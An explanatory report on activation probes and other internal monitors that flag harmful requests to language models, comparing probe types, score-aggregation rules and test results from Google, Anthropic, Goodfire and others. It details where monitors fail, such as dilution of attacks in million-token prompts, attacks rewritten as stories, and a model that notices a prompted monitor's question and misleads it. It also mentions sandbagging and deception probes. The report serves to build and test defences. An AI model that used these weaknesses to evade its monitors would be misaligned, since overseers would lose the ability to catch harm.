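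Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Sparse-autoencoder probes sometimes beat the alternatives on a particular dataset, but adding them to the other methods did not consistently improve on the best combination of those methods alone. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

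Tillman and Mossing's results were more favourable. Their autoencoder had about 512,000 features, and they recorded each feature's highest value in each passage. With enough training examples, a probe on these values generally outperformed a probe on the raw activation of the last token. But when they trained the probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, the feature probe generalised worse than the raw probe, which agrees with the other two studies.

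The clearest positive result comes from a commercial deployment, described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). The Japanese company Rakuten uses a monitor to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so that software can remove these details. For privacy reasons, the developers could not train on real customers' details, so they trained every probe on synthetic messages and then tested it on real ones. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features found a larger share of the personal information in real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed the sparse-autoencoder probes.

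The settings differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Goodfire suggests four:

- The change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the changes in the earlier studies.
- Its dictionary of features is smaller. It has 8 features for every number in the activation, where most earlier studies used 32.
- Its probes label each token, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts.
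- Many of the messages are in Japanese, which the underlying model handles less well. On English alone, the feature probes did not win.

The type of target may matter as much as any of these factors. A phone number is visible in a few tokens, and a dictionary of features could easily include one for phone numbers, but harmful intent depends on how the parts of a request fit together. Smith and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues found sparse autoencoders did better on simple datasets where one feature closely matched the target.

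The Rakuten result warrants caution because Goodfire sells interpretability tools and nobody outside the two companies has repeated the experiment. A small text classifier that the developers trained for the task did as well as the feature probes at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal information, and better at finding at least half of each piece. The probes also read a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that runs beside Rakuten's main model, so they can find personal information in a message but can't show what the main model will do.

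Features have been more clearly useful for inspecting training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so any probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They corrected the data before training the probes, and the linear probe's excellent results partly depend on that correction. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar data faults using simpler methods.

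### Asking the model a question first

The probes described so far use whatever the model computes while it works. Prompted probing first asks the model about the target. It appends a yes-or-no question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and runs the model over both. A linear probe then reads the activation of the last token, just before the answer. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the question causes the model to gather the relevant information at that token.

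One study compared prompted probing with ordinary probes, feature probes and asking the model for its answer. The targets were harassment and violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand, factual errors in GPT-4o's answers to difficult questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probing generally worked best when training examples were scarce, but feature probes did as well when there were more examples. Prompted probing also generalised to new kinds of data at least as well as ordinary probing.

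Every kind of probe detected factual errors in GPT-4o's answers much better than GPT-4o did when asked directly, so the activations contained usable information about errors that was missing from the model's yes-or-no answers. However, the test probably left out the hardest questions. GPT-4o answered each question five times, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right all five times or wrong all five times.

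Adding the model's yes-or-no answer to the prompted probe's score brought almost no further improvement. Combining prompted probing with sparse-autoencoder features also gave little improvement over either alone, which suggests that the two methods recover much the same information.

Prompted probing takes more compute than ordinary probing because the model has to process the conversation again with a question attached. It is therefore better suited to a second check on suspicious traffic than to a first check on all traffic. If the question comes after the passage, the model can process the passage once for several questions. Tillman and Mossing found this order almost as effective as also naming the target at the start.

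The question could also reveal the monitor to a model that was trying to hide something, and the model might then respond in a way that misled the probe. An ordinary probe adds no question that could trigger this. Tillman and Mossing raise this as a possibility for future models and do not think it is happening yet.

Their comparison probably underestimates plain text monitoring, because they put little effort into prompt wording and did not let the model reason before answering. They also mention, without giving figures, that a much smaller text classifier, trained on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence. So in both this study and Rakuten's, a specialised text classifier did about as well as the best internal signal. A team with enough labelled text for a narrow target should try such a classifier before building anything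 more elaborate.

### Signals that need no examples of harm

Neither entropy nor distance from normal activations is specific to harm, so each can mislead when a team uses it as an alarm. The entropy of the next token, for example, can be high for reasons that don't matter. A model may hesitate between "Paris" and "The" as the first word of an answer although both lead to the same answer. Semantic entropy tries to avoid this problem. The software samples several complete answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups:

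H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model says where a scientist was born in five differently worded answers, and four of them mean Paris and one means Lyon. If each wording counts separately, the entropy is 2.32 bits. By meaning, the shares are 80% and 20%, and the entropy is only 0.72 bits.

Semantic entropy is a sensible signal for answers that the model is making up, because invented answers tend to vary. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. A model can also write working ransomware with low entropy, so low entropy is no evidence of safety. Measuring it requires several full answers to each question, which makes it more like an extra test than a reading from the original run.

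Yeats and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Healy and colleagues that compared probes with consistency checks on repeated outputs for detecting errors in an agent's choice of tool. The study covered three models, and Yeats and colleagues describe its probes as lightweight and effective. This is some evidence for using probes where labels exist, but the study concerns mistakes rather than misuse.

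For distance from normal activations, a common formula is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average activation in ordinary traffic and Σ describes how much activations usually vary in each direction and together. Suppose an activation is 3 units from the average in a direction where the usual spread is 3, and another is 1 unit away where the usual spread is 0.2. The first has a distance of 1 and the second has a distance of 5.

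Goodfire notes that activations grow larger as the context gets longer, and cut its texts into pieces of at most 128 tokens partly for this reason. Without a similar correction, a distance monitor might raise an alarm on any long document because of its length alone. A distance monitor could also miss requests for attack code that resemble ordinary programming requests.

Tillman and Mossing tested another kind of label-free signal. They added the monitoring question to each passage, took the differences between the activations of pairs of passages, and found the direction in which those differences varied most. They needed labels only to decide which end of this direction meant harm. The resulting score never did better than asking the model directly, so it gave no reason to read the activations. Label-free signals may still help find unfamiliar cases for people to examine, but there is much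 weaker evidence for using them as alarms for a known harm than for using trained probes.

### Descriptions in words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. The natural language autoencoders developed by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic are more open-ended because they produce a written description of an activation.

The method has the same basic structure as a sparse autoencoder, but with text in place of the list of features. One language model turns an activation into text, and another turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. Investigators don't have to label the activation or say in advance what to look for, so the text can mention something they had not thought of.

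The descriptions are not fully reliable because the training reward depends on how well the text helps to rebuild the activation, and only indirectly on whether each statement is true. A description can get the general subject right and still contain invented details. For example, if the description of an activation from a chemistry lesson wrongly mentioned a weapon, a live monitor that searched descriptions for dangerous subjects would raise a false alarm. An investigator could compare the description with the conversation and with descriptions of nearby tokens, and reject the detail if nothing else supported it.

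The other obstacle is compute, because a language model has to write a passage for every activation it describes. If each description were 100 tokens long, describing one activation per token in a thousand-token conversation would require generating 100,000 tokens.

Both problems matter less in an audit, where people study a small number of selected activations and have time to check what they find. If auditors repeatedly found the same suspicious theme, the team could collect labelled examples of it and train an ordinary probe to check every request.

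### The candidates compared

The studies use different targets, models and measures, so their scores cannot be ranked against each other. The table lists what each signal requires and where researchers have tested it.

| Signal | What it needs | What it can detect | Where it has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | Labelled examples and a good choice of layer | Any labelled target that the layer represents simply | Harmful intent, high-stakes requests, tool-call errors |
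| Linear probe, all layers | Many labelled examples and access to every layer | The same, with evidence from several stages of the computation | Attempts to extract weapons-related information from Claude |
| Non-linear or polynomial probe | Many labelled examples and more careful training | Targets that depend on combinations of facts | Cyberattack prompts to Gemini; harmful prompts to four open-weight models |
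| Sparse-autoencoder features | A trained autoencoder and labelled examples | Targets that match one or a few features | Harmful intent (worse than a linear probe); personal information at Rakuten (better than other probes) |
| Prompted probe | Some labelled examples and another run of the model | A target that the question can name | Harassment, violence, factual errors and film reviews |
| Next-token entropy | The next-token probabilities | Hesitation over wording or content | No direct test in the comparisons above |
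| Semantic entropy | Several full answers and a way to group them by meaning | Answers that vary in meaning, including many invented ones | A related consistency check, on errors in tool choice |
| Distance from normal activations | A sample of ordinary traffic | Unusual inputs, harmful or not | No direct test in the comparisons above |
| Description in words | Two trained language models and a person to check the text | Subjects that nobody chose in advance | Anthropic's research on explaining activations |

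## How are token scores turned into one decision?

A probe scores each token, and an aggregation rule combines those scores into one. The rule is part of the signal because, with the same model and activations, one rule can catch nearly every attack hidden in a long document while another misses nearly all of them.

Let zₜ be the probe's total for token t before the sigmoid, in a text of n tokens. A positive total leans towards "harmful". The table below applies five common rules to two versions of an invented prompt, one 10,000 tokens long and the other a million. In both, 50 consecutive tokens ask for help with an attack and have zₜ = +4, while every other token belongs to harmless code and has zₜ = −2.

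| Rule | Formula | Score at 10,000 tokens | Score at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n | −1.97 | −2.00 |
| Attention weighting | Σ e^(sₜ) vₜ / Σ e^(sₜ) | +2.02 | −1.88 |
| Exponential moving average | highest Eₜ, where Eₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁ | +4.00 | +4.00 |
| Maximum | highest zₜ | +4.00 | +4.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest (zₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + … + zₜ) / m | +4.00 | +4.00 |

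The mean for the shorter prompt is (50 × 4 − 9,950 × 2) / 10,000 = −1.97, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack in it. This failure is called dilution.

An exponential moving average mixes each new score with the average so far. The constant α sets how quickly older scores lose weight, and the table uses α = 0.5. A rolling mean averages the scores of the last m tokens (here, m = 10), and the rule uses the highest of these averages in the text.

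Attention weighting lets some tokens count more than others. The probe learns two sets of weights. One produces sₜ, which sets how much the token counts, and the other produces vₜ, the token's harm score. In the table, both equal zₜ. A harmful token then counts e⁶, or about 403, times as much as a harmless one, so 50 harmful tokens outweigh 9,950 harmless ones but not 999,950. Training can increase this ratio, but at any fixed ratio, enough harmless text will outweigh the harmful tokens.

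A team can also score only the last token, one of three options in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). This relies on the model having carried the relevant information forward to that token. Last-token scoring performed consistently badly in the stakes experiments of McKenzie and colleagues.

All five rules in the table can run while a model is still writing. Attention weighting looks as if it would need every earlier token again at each step, but Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. If A is the weighted average so far and Z the sum of the weights, a new token changes them to

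Z_new = Z + e^(s), A_new = A + (e^(s) / Z_new)(v − A),

so the software keeps two numbers for each attention average and discards the activations. There is still a practical difference. An attention average can fall again as harmless text follows, whereas a maximum never falls.

### The price of taking a maximum

The last three rules in the table avoid dilution because each keeps a highest value. But a long text gives a highest value many chances to be wrong. Suppose a harmless document has 1,000 separate windows, each with a 0.01% chance of crossing the threshold by accident. If the windows are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

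1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. With 90,000 windows, which is what a 900,000-token prompt gives at 10 tokens each, a false alarm is almost certain. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% over 1,000 windows, the team would need a rate of about 0.001% per window. Real windows are not independent, because neighbouring passages tend to share a subject, so the true rate rises more slowly than this. It still rises.

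If token scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of a million about 4.9. A threshold on the highest score that suits short prompts is therefore too low for long ones. The mean, by contrast, varies less by chance as the text gets longer.

### Google's test on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these rules, using probes they built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, none of which was long and only 41 of which were attacks spread over several turns.

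They deliberately made the validation and test data differ from the training data. The harmless training traffic came from one Google product, and the harmless validation and test traffic came from another. They chose thresholds on a validation set whose harmless prompts excluded coding, while the short harmless test prompts were all about coding. Four kinds of test data appeared in neither training nor validation: long attacks, long harmless prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks rewritten as stories.

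The researchers made the long harmless prompts, which averaged over 900,000 tokens, by surrounding a user's coding question with code from related public projects. For the long attacks, they put a short harmful request at the start of such a prompt, at the end, or just before the last project.

Each design was trained 100 times, and the run with the lowest validation error was chosen. The validation set had no long prompts, so this method could not favour runs that handled long prompts well. The chosen run often did much worse on the test data than the best of the 100 runs.

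The table shows eight of the sixteen classifiers. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. The weighted error in the last row counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

| Test data | Mean, linear | Moving average, linear | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | Attention-trained, scored by maximum | Rolling means (selected) | AlphaEvolve design | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
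|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | | | | |
| Short harmless prompts | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.88 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Short hard negatives | 11.41 | 16.78 | 10.07 | 7.04 | 17.45 | 6.71 | 5.37 | 14.09 |
| Long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 13.55 | 0.0 | 1.17 | 43.97 | 1.23 | 1.72 | 0.7 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.20 | 75.41 | 3.28 | 4.92 | 70.49 | 11.48 | 6.56 | 19.67 |
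| **Missed attacks** | | | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69 | 11.37 | 9.98 | 9.40 | 8.35 | 8.58 | 9.74 | 8.58 |
| Long attacks | 99.13 | 1.73 | 87.88 | 1.34 | 0.0 | 3.03 | 4.76 | 6.06 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32 | 5.41 | 35.91 | 29.34 | 2.70 | 26.25 | 32.05 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.33 | 0.8 | 2.41 | 11.28 | 8.74 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56 | 14.15 | 43.39 | 35.50 | 3.94 | 42.46 | 27.61 | 20.65 |
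| **Weighted error** | 6.18 | 8.63 | 3.53 | 2.38 | 21.93 | 2.64 | 2.53 | 2.04 |

The mean probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks, and the attention probe missed 87.88%. On short attacks, they missed only 13.69% and 9.98%, so tests on short prompts would not have revealed the problem. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. This combination of many misses and no false alarms is expected from dilution, but it contradicts the paper's statement in one passage that attention weighting raises too many alarms on long prompts.

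The probe the researchers selected for further work, labeled "Rolling means" above, takes an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. Harmless text outside a window therefore cannot dilute an attack inside it. This probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.23% of long harmless prompts. These figures seem to come from 7 misses among 231 attacks and 10 false alarms among 812 harmless prompts, since those counts reproduce the percentages exactly. The improvement over the mean is far too large to be chance, but a difference of one or two percentage points between the better designs means little.

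### Variants that raised too many alarms

Some designs instead flagged too many harmless prompts. When the researchers trained an attention probe and only afterward switched to using its highest token score, it caught all the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts. Training with the maximum from the start reduced that to 7.76%, which suggests that the probe's weights and the aggregation rule have to suit each other.

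Increasing the number of attention heads from the usual 10 to 20 raised the share of long harmless prompts that the maximum-trained probe flagged from 7.76% to 82.14%. A head is one pair of weight sets, and this version of the maximum adds up the highest token score from each head. A plausible reason for the increase is that the sum then contains 20 maxima, all of which tend to be higher in a long text.

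These error rates combine two faults that need different fixes. The probe may rank harmless documents above attacks, or a threshold set on short prompts may be wrong for long ones even if the ranking is good. If only the threshold is wrong, a team could set a separate one for each range of lengths. That would require long harmless prompts for validation, but not for training.

The moving average also did badly, raising false alarms on 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. But with α set to 0.5, the last four tokens make up about 94% of its score, so it behaves much like a plain maximum. This result is therefore little evidence against moving averages that give more weight to earlier tokens.

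### No method won everywhere

Of the eight classifiers above, the attention probe scored by a maximum missed the fewest attacks of every kind, but it raised too many false alarms to be usable. Of the two best designs trained on short prompts, the rolling-means probe did better on known jailbreaks, and the AlphaEvolve design did better on attacks rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text, missed the fewest multi-turn attacks of any classifier with a tolerable false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, but it flagged about a fifth of the harmless multi-turn conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that no method is best under every distribution shift.

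The researchers' statistical test supports a cautious choice. They resampled their 100 training runs many times to see how often one design would beat another. The rolling-means probe always beat the two linear probes, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. A third design, trained with rolling means but scored by a maximum, had a slightly lower weighted error than the selected probe (2.50% against 2.64%), but they did not choose it because its results varied much more between runs. They also write that this third design outperforms all the language models they tested, but their figures show lower weighted errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%).

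The selected probe missed 42.46% of the attacks disguised as stories, about as many as the plain attention probe, and flagged 6.71% of the short hard negatives. Two probes scored by a maximum missed fewer of these attacks but raised more false alarms. The one trained with rolling means missed 22.97% of the attacks and flagged 12.75% of the short hard negatives. The attention-trained one missed only 3.94% but flagged 17.45%.

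Text classifiers also suffer from dilution. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, missed 55.41% of the long attacks when prompted to look for them. *LongGuard* (2026) traces the same failure inside safety classifiers that read text. As harmless material accumulates around an unsafe passage, the token used for the classifier's decision attends less to that passage. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage throughout the text, attention to it was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so the cause was the share of unsafe text rather than the length. A team can't assume that a text classifier will catch what its probe misses in a long document.

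### Training on long prompts instead

An attention probe can cope with length if its training data are long. The version trained that way missed 1.34% of long attacks, with 1.17% false alarms on long harmless prompts, and had the lowest weighted error of any probe. (Its 1.34% is not a possible share of 231 prompts, so the researchers may have tested it on a different set.)

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for a million-token prompt are so large that the full training set did not fit in the processors' memory, and the team had to write software to move data in and out. A large developer might accept that cost for a single small probe, but it is a heavier burden for a team that wants to compare many designs with 100 runs each.

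One such comparison used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The best one records both the highest and lowest values across all tokens, so the search found a kind of maximum on its own. The paper presents this design as handling long prompts after training only on short ones. The probe's weights were trained only on short prompts, but according to an appendix, the scores that guided the search used some long-context data. The rolling-means probe is therefore better evidence that changing the rule can substitute for long training data.

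### When an average works better

The ranking of the rules can reverse on short texts. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on their high-stakes datasets and found that attention weighting, the mean and weighting each token by its own score all did better than the maximum and the maximum of 40-token rolling means. They suggest this is because stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The two maximum rules came close only on medical notes, perhaps because particular words reveal the stakes there.

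Kramár and colleagues found a milder version of this on ordinary classification datasets, such as ethics questions and news topics, where the training and test data were similar. Plain attention weighting did slightly better on these than the designs that had solved the long-context problem.

Averages also suit evidence that persists once it appears. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) applies an error probe at each token of a model's written reasoning, using the average of all activations so far. In reasoning with a corrupted number, the score crossed the threshold once the number appeared and stayed above it to the end. In correct reasoning, the score sometimes rose above the threshold briefly near the beginning and then settled below it, so taking the maximum score would have raised a false alarm.

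The best rule for combining token scores depends on what fraction of the text shows the target and how much that fraction varies. A coding service whose users paste in whole projects needs a rule that can detect a target present in only 50 of a million tokens. The same rule may be less accurate than others for a chatbot with short conversations.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

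Anthropic's probe has a harder task than Google's because it scores the answer as the model writes it, and Cunningham and colleagues have only one label per exchange.

The simplest training method would give every token the label of its exchange. Suppose two users ask the same harmless questions about pesticides, and one conversation then turns to nerve agents. The shared opening would be labeled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other. Because the two openings are identical, a probe gives them the same score, and training would push that score towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

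Their training method avoids this in four steps:

1. The linear probe computes a total zₜ for every token.
2. The software replaces each total with the average of the latest 16, z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16. One odd token then has little effect by itself.
3. It computes a loss Lₜ at each position by comparing sigmoid(z̄ₜ) with the label of the exchange. The loss is −ln(score) if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − score) if it is harmless.
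4. It adds the losses up, giving most weight to the positions where the probe scores highest for harm: loss = Σ wₜLₜ, where wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄/τ).

The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. With a very small τ, only the highest-scoring position counts, and with a very large one, all positions count equally. Anthropic used τ = 1.

A harmful exchange might have two positions, an opening at z̄ = −3 and a harmful passage at z̄ = +3. The loss is 3.05 for the opening, where the probe's low score disagrees with the label, and 0.05 for the passage. With equal weights, the average loss is 1.55, and nearly all of it comes from the opening, which the probe correctly scored as harmless. Softmax weights of 0.0025 and 0.9975 reduce the total to about 0.06, so training puts little pressure on the probe to raise its score for the opening.

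Suppose the same two scores occur in a harmless exchange. The +3 is now a confident mistake, with a loss of 3.05 and a weight of 0.9975. The total loss is about 3.04, compared with 1.55 under equal weights. The method therefore penalizes false alarms heavily but penalizes "harmless" scores on a harmless opening only lightly. This suits how the monitor is used, since a single alarm can cut off the rest of an answer. Weighting by the size of the score regardless of its sign would not work, because a confident "harmless" score on the opening would again be penalized heavily.

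Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with and without the averaging and the weighting. Attacks succeeded most often against the probe with neither, less often with either one, and least often with both. An averaging window of about 16 tokens worked best, and more attacks got through with no averaging or with much longer windows.

The researchers also tried training the probe on the highest score so far, which resembles how a live monitor raises an alarm, but this gave worse results. They say this method can make training difficult because only the highest-scoring token affects the probe's weights at each step. Results were still worse when they started with ordinary scores and moved gradually to the highest score.

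### Why the deployed score uses a moving average

In deployment, Anthropic replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average. This requires storing only one number per conversation, whereas the window requires storing the last 16 scores so that the oldest can be dropped when a new one arrives. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), which tests ways of smoothing a model's token-by-token confidence, mentions the same advantage.

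An exponential moving average can give a different score from a 16-token window average, depending on α. Suppose that a technical term scores +20 in a harmless text whose other tokens score −2. The window average rises to −0.6, while the moving average rises to 0.2 with α = 0.1 and to 9 with α = 0.5. With α = 2/17, the average age of the tokens, by weight, is the same as in the window, but about 14% of the weight falls on tokens older than those in the window. Anthropic's researchers did not try training with the moving average, because the window worked well and was easy to implement. A team that copies the method should set its threshold on the moving average, since that is the score it will use.

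Because an alarm at any token counts, the deployed rule in effect uses the maximum token score over the whole answer, so longer answers have more chances of a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by setting the threshold on whole conversations, which works as long as real conversations are about as long as those in the calibration set. Their comparison of probe designs cut every exchange off at 20,000 tokens, so its good results do not extend to the million-token prompts in Google's test.

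Other rules for live scores come from statistics. The CUSUM test, which *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* uses to detect a sudden drop in confidence, can be adapted to harm by reversing the sign:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ).

The running sum grows while scores stay above κ and returns to zero when they fall. In the invented prompt at the start of this section, with κ = 1, the sum stays at zero through the harmless code and gains 3 for every harmful token, so a threshold of 20 would trigger an alarm on the seventh harmful token. A single harmful token would raise the sum only to 3, and the next harmless token would reset it to zero. The paper tests the method on mathematical reasoning, and how well it detects misuse is unknown.

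### Requiring evidence in more than one place

A few alarming words can still push a 16-token average over the threshold. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that this caused false alarms in harmless expert discussions of biology and chemistry. The paper, which has co-authors at Anthropic, modifies Anthropic's method. In training, the modified version uses the mean of the eight highest window averages, so that one high window is not enough. It also adds a small penalty when the high scores in a harmless exchange are uneven.

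The researchers used probes on three open-weight models to compare this method with Google's and Anthropic's on requests about chemical weapons. They scored each method, as a percentage, with a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates.

| Training and aggregation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's rolling means with attention | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
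| Anthropic's 16-token average and softmax weights | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Average of the top eight windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Top eight windows with the penalty | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

Google's rule came last on all three models. This does not contradict Google's own study, because the exchanges here averaged about 3,000 tokens and so had much less harmless text to dilute the evidence. Switching from Anthropic's rule to the top eight windows added one to two points, which on Llama is less than the standard deviation between training runs. Changing what the probe read made a larger difference. On the same chemical data, reading the output of each layer's feed-forward part instead of the residual stream added 6.6 to 12 points.

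A raised score over a short passage can also satisfy the requirement for several windows, without evidence from separate parts of a conversation. The windows overlap, each starting one token after the last, so eight of them can fit within 23 tokens, and one extreme token appears in 16 different windows.

He and colleagues report that false alarms remain common in long professional conversations full of technical terms. The high scores are sustained because the experts discuss dangerous substances from beginning to end. If the probe has learned to recognise the vocabulary, no rule for combining the scores can separate these experts from people planning harm.

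## How can a team tell that a signal tracks something other than the harm?

A probe learns whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones. If alarming words appear in every harmful example and in no harmless one, a probe that detects the words fits the data as well as one that detects the harm. Both will score highly on test data from the same source. A team can tell them apart only by testing them on harmless messages that use alarming words or harmful messages that don't.

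### How a shortcut beats the target

In the invented data below, all of the harmful training messages are about locks and none of the harmless ones are. Each activation has two numbers, one for the message's topic (+3 for locks, −3 for anything else) and one for its intent (+1 for harmful, −1 for harmless). The topic numbers are larger because we assume that most words in a message reflect its topic and only a few reflect its intent.

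| Message | Use | Truth | Topic | Intent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open my neighbour's front door without a key | training | harmful | +3 | +1 | +10 |
| Copy a hotel's master key to get into guests' rooms | training | harmful | +3 | +1 | +10 |
| Plan a week of vegetarian dinners | training | harmless | −3 | −1 | −10 |
| Translate a letter to my landlord | training | harmless | −3 | −1 | −10 |
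| Replace the lock on my own shed | test | harmless | +3 | −1 | +8 |
| Trick my grandmother into sending me money | test | harmful | −3 | +1 | −8 |

If both weights start at zero, training raises each one in proportion to how much its number differs between the two groups. The topic's weight ends up three times as large as the intent's, so the total is 3 × topic + 1 × intent, and the topic contributes nine times as much to it as the intent does. With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies all four training messages correctly, but it raises a false alarm on the shed lock and misses the fraud.

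An ordinary test might not reveal the problem. Suppose a test set is half harmful and half harmless, and one message in ten in each half breaks the link between locks and harm. The harmful messages about locks, 90% of the harmful ones, outscore every harmless message. The other 10% still outscore the nine in ten harmless messages that have nothing to do with locks. The AUROC is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99,

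although the probe is wrong about every message that breaks the link.

A probe can also learn to detect writing style instead of harm. If a language model writes the harmful examples and real users write the harmless ones, the probe can learn to recognise the language model's prose. Similarly, if the monitored model wrote the replies in the harmless examples but people or another model wrote those in the harmful ones, the probe could learn to recognise text that the monitored model would not have produced.

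### Implied harm in instructions to a robot

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) found a likely shortcut while testing monitors for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models cannot refuse, so a monitor has to catch harmful requests.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write reasons for doing five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove. Each reason had a harmless version and three harmful versions (implied, stated and blunt). In one implied version, the speaker says that a cat likes to sit on the stovetop and that they want her to learn not to. In the stated version, the speaker adds that the hot surface will burn her paws, and in the blunt version, the speaker says they want to burn them. Human annotators saw harmful intent in 82% of the implied versions and 10% of the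 harmless ones.

Karne and Balaji trained the probes to separate blunt instructions from harmless ones, holding out one task at a time for testing. The probes used activations averaged over the instruction's tokens. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order. The table shows the percentage of the 51 instructions of each kind that each classifier flagged.

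| Classifier | Harmless | Implied harm | Stated harm | Blunt harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0 | 57 | 76 | 96 |
| Probe on Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0 | 6 | 49 | 100 |
| Probe on Gemma 2B (language model) | 0 | 4 | 29 | 96 |
| Probe on PaliGemma (language and images) | 0 | 25 | 65 | 100 |
| Probe on OpenVLA-OFT (robot model) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Probe on π0.5 (robot model) | 2 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

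The table leaves out a probe on Prismatic-7B that the researchers consider not comparable because one of its thresholds was far too low. The word counter flagged more of the implied and stated harm than any remaining probe. These rates are noisy because each probe's threshold was in effect the highest score among 40 to 47 harmless instructions. By AUROC, which needs no threshold, only the probes on the two robot models did worse than the word counter on stated harm. They scored 0.80 and 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the word counter and 1.00 for the other probes.

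The researchers also let an automatic search choose the layer. With no restriction, it chose the input end of both robot models, and on four of the five held-out tasks for OpenVLA-OFT it chose layer 0. The vectors there are token embeddings, which do not yet depend on the surrounding words. If eₜ is the embedding of token t, the probe's total for an instruction of n tokens is

w·(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + b = (w·e₁ + … + w·eₙ)/n + b.

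A word contributes the same amount to the probe's score wherever it appears, so the probe is effectively counting words. Its AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 matched that of the bag-of-words classifier. The researchers then excluded the first quarter of the layers, a rule they set before seeing any results from the restricted search.

The words that revealed which version was harmful may have had little to do with danger. In all three examples that the paper prints in full, the harmless version includes "please" in its request and none of the nine harmful versions does. A classifier could do well on these three by detecting politeness, though the other 48 examples may not follow the same pattern.

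The probes may have learned to detect harm, but their high scores on the language models are weak evidence of it, because vocabulary alone was enough to produce such scores. The word counter's success doesn't show that counting words would work in deployment either, because real users would not reproduce the habits of one language model. Vocabulary can't fully explain why scores fell after robot training, since every model received the same text. But training might have made the intent, the vocabulary, or both harder to read. Karne and Balaji suggest testing this with harmless controls that have matched vocabulary.

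### Deception probes

Deception is an even harder target, because the same false sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published the best-known probe for it in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers instruct the monitored model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They then insert the start of a factual statement as its reply, such as "The blue whale is the", stopping before the statement becomes true or false. The reply is the same under both instructions, so the probe has to detect the instruction's effect on the activations.

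Apollo's probe was trained only on short facts, but it reached AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets about insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Apollo also reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work at AISI in *Did you lie?* (2026) and matched its detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of all pooled token scores, whereas the described method averages the scores within each reply and allows 1% of replies to be flagged. Correcting the error lowered detection on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The probe and its scores had not changed, so the original threshold must have been lower and would have flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies.

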